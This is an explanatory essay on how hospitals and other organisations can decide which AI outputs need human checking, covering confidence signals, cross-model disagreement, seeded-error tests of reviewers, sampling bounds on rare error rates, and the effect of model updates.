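Asking an AI how confident it is works badly as a way to decide how much human checking its answer needs. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, tested how well AI models' stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate model that the researchers trained to score the answers reached 86%. This model was weakest on the hardest questions,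 where even correct answers tended to contain hedges.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a medical model whose confidence stayed high even on a test where it was right only 22% of the time. If a hospital sent only this model's low-confidence answers to a doctor, the doctor would never see most of the mistakes.

Disagreement between several AI systems may be a better signal. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, ran eight speech-recognition systems on 50 recordings of medical teaching. The words on which six or fewer systems agreed made up 28.6% of the text and contained 93.7% of the errors. A person who checked only those words could therefore find nearly all the errors, if they recognised each one they looked at. However, the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results, and real consultations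 are messier than prepared lectures. The method also can't flag an error that every system makes.

An output that is probably wrong isn't always the best one to check, because the reviewer may be unable to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (*Risk Is Not Review Value*, 2026) rank answers by a formula very close to the rule above: the probability of an error, times how easily a reviewer can correct it, times its impact, divided by the cost of the review. They tested the formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, when only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone selected almost as many wrong answers as the formula did, but only about 43 of them could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 under the formula.

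No humans took part in this test, and the researchers set the values for impact and ease of correction themselves. Their ranking left more severe errors unreviewed because those were harder to correct. That would be a mistake in a hospital, where a pharmacist can stop a wrong dose even if they can't work out the right one.

The stakes can matter more than the AI's confidence when choosing which outputs a person should check. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated human review of an AI that assigns billing codes to hospital admissions. Reviewing the 20% of admissions with the highest estimated financial risk cut the total risk by 43.2%. Choosing by the AI's confidence cut it by 19.7%, no better than choosing at random (20.0%). When the simulated reviewers missed 30% of the errors, choosing by financial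 risk still cut the total by 30.2%. The simulation didn't include reviewers who change correct codes to wrong ones, and it used much the same measure to choose the admissions as to score the result, which favours choosing by financial risk.

Reviewers may not need to examine the whole output either. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, which an AI scored first. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as adding all ten. The most useful aspects were those where human opinions varied in ways that the AI's scores didn't predict and that affected the overall score. The result is probably optimistic because the researchers used an AI to extract the human judgements from existing reviews. But it supports asking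 a pharmacist to check whether a drug is due today rather than to repeat a calculation that software already does well.

A hospital also needs to check some of the outputs that its signal clears, whatever signal it uses. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) sorts AI-labelled text into automatic acceptance, a light audit or full review. Experts then audited 20% of the automatically accepted labels to see how many were wrong. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) similarly proposes that people inspect random samples as well as flagged results when AI agents do research.

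### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A hospital can estimate g by seeding errors in the AI's outputs and counting how many the checkers catch. This is easier with AI drafts than with syringes, because software can show the checker an altered draft and restore the original before anything reaches a patient. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend testing human overseers this way under their normal workload. They also suggest limiting how many outputs each person reviews, and adding reviewers or slowing the AI down when the queue gets too long.

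Airports test luggage screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. About 100 tests each were enough to compare screeners roughly. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, needed about 200.

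The researchers also compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests, so seeded errors seem to measure a relevant skill. But screeners detected a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, probably because some of the images looked artificial. A hospital should therefore expect seeded errors to overstate g, and should seed mistakes its AI has actually made instead of inventing easy ones.

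Detection at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners had learned to recognise the images. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. Their data didn't include false alarms, which a hospital also needs to know about. The hospital can estimate w by recording how often checkers change drafts known to be correct.

Comparing one checker with two takes many more seeded errors than comparing two airport screeners might suggest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 11.4 points, a hospital needs about 240 seeded errors under each arrangement, or about 8,000 drafts each if 3% of drafts contain a seeded error. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep checkers alert through the prevalence effect, so detection may fall if the hospital stops seeding after the test.

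### Estimating the error rate from a sample

To estimate p, a hospital can take a random sample of outputs before anyone has checked them and have experts review them. The experts need plenty of time, and they shouldn't know what the ordinary checkers decided. A second sample, taken after the check, shows how many errors get through. Experts disagree about what counts as an error. The two nurses who reviewed the bladder cancer texts initially gave different ratings to a quarter of them.

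If the experts find no errors in n outputs, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works because the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true error rate, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

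If experts check 300 outputs and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000 outputs, the upper limit falls to 0.1%. If the experts notice only two in three errors, these limits rise to 1.5% and 0.15%.

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs a year and makes a fatal error in one of every 100,000, or ten a year. A random sample of 3,000 outputs has only a 3% chance of including one of those errors. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, experts would need to review 300,000 outputs without finding a fatal error, which would take 25,000 hours at 5 minutes each. Random sampling can't realistically measure errors this rare, so a hospital has to look for them deliberately by testing the AI on dangerous cases and investigating near misses. It also has to set limits that the AI can't exceed.

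Sampling also does little to stop rare errors. In an example from Baudin, a factory receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier whose last million parts included three defective ones. Without inspection, today's delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding nothing wrong raises this only to 99.7%.

The 3/n limit is a cautious upper bound, so it is a poor choice for p in the rule. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A formula that Baudin takes from Laplace gives a more moderate estimate of 1/(n + 2), or about 0.33% after 300 error-free outputs. The hospital can calculate the value of a check with this estimate and again with the upper limit. If both calculations agree on whether the check is worthwhile, a larger sample won't change the decision.

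### Where the calculation is weakest

The harm, H, is usually the least certain input. Nobody knows whether a confusing letter does £100 or £1,000 of harm on average. One solution is to calculate the break-even value, c/(p × g), and ask whether the real harm is likely to be higher. For the patient letter the break-even value is about £190, and people can discuss whether the harm exceeds that without agreeing on an exact figure. Even a precise measure of harm can be the wrong one. When Chen's team removed each of 20 financially important codes from patients' records, the removal never changed the payment category under the American system for 14 of them.

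Errors also cluster. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time overall might be wrong 0.1% of the time for most patients and 18% for the 5% with kidney disease. A hospital that relied on the average would check everyone's outputs lightly, when it should check the kidney patients' outputs closely and leave most of the others unchecked.

Clustering makes samples less informative too. If 300 outputs come from ten clinics, and an error at a clinic affects all of its outputs, the sample amounts to ten observations. Even if none of the ten clinics has an error, up to a quarter of all clinics could still have the problem. Papadakis notes that Deming's rule assumes continuous monitoring of the production process, with no batches from periods when the process was out of control. In several of the factories he describes, the process never became good enough to stop inspecting every piece.

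An AI agent's uncaught error can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that the harm per unreviewed action grows as people review fewer actions. If h is the harm from one isolated action, c is the cost of reviewing it, and β is how strongly errors spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), if that is between 0 and 1. For example, if h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. If errors didn't spread, it would be best to review nothing. So when errors build on each other, checking only some actions can be best even if all the actions look alike.

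An update to the AI can make all these measurements obsolete. The new version may make fewer errors but different ones, which changes g as well as p. At 50 sampled outputs a week, collecting 3,000 takes more than a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model several times by then. The hospital should record which version produced each output and, after a major update, return to fuller checking until it has new results. Some tools can be adjusted quickly for a new model. When Hayes and colleagues applied their scoring model to four AI models it hadn't been trained on, its probabilities were off by about 26 percentage points on average, but adjusting them with 100 labelled answers reduced the error to between 6 and 8 points. Those 100 answers provide much less information about how often the new AI makes a rare, dangerous mistake.

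Finally, an organisation may owe a person a check even when checking isn't worth the cost on average. Suppose an AI recommends refusing someone's disability benefit. Averaged across all claims, a review might cost more than the expected harm from errors, but the claimant can still reasonably demand that somebody look at their case. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) discusses the related problem of AI models giving conflicting predictions about the same individual, and cites work by Frohnapfel and colleagues connecting this to the accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act. Two models could be equally accurate overall and still disagree about this claimant, so overall accuracy doesn't explain why the claimant should accept the result.

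Such a duty requires a minimum amount of checking regardless of the cost calculation, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at finding errors. *Beyond accuracy* also cites Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight often assume abilities that reviewers haven't been shown to have.
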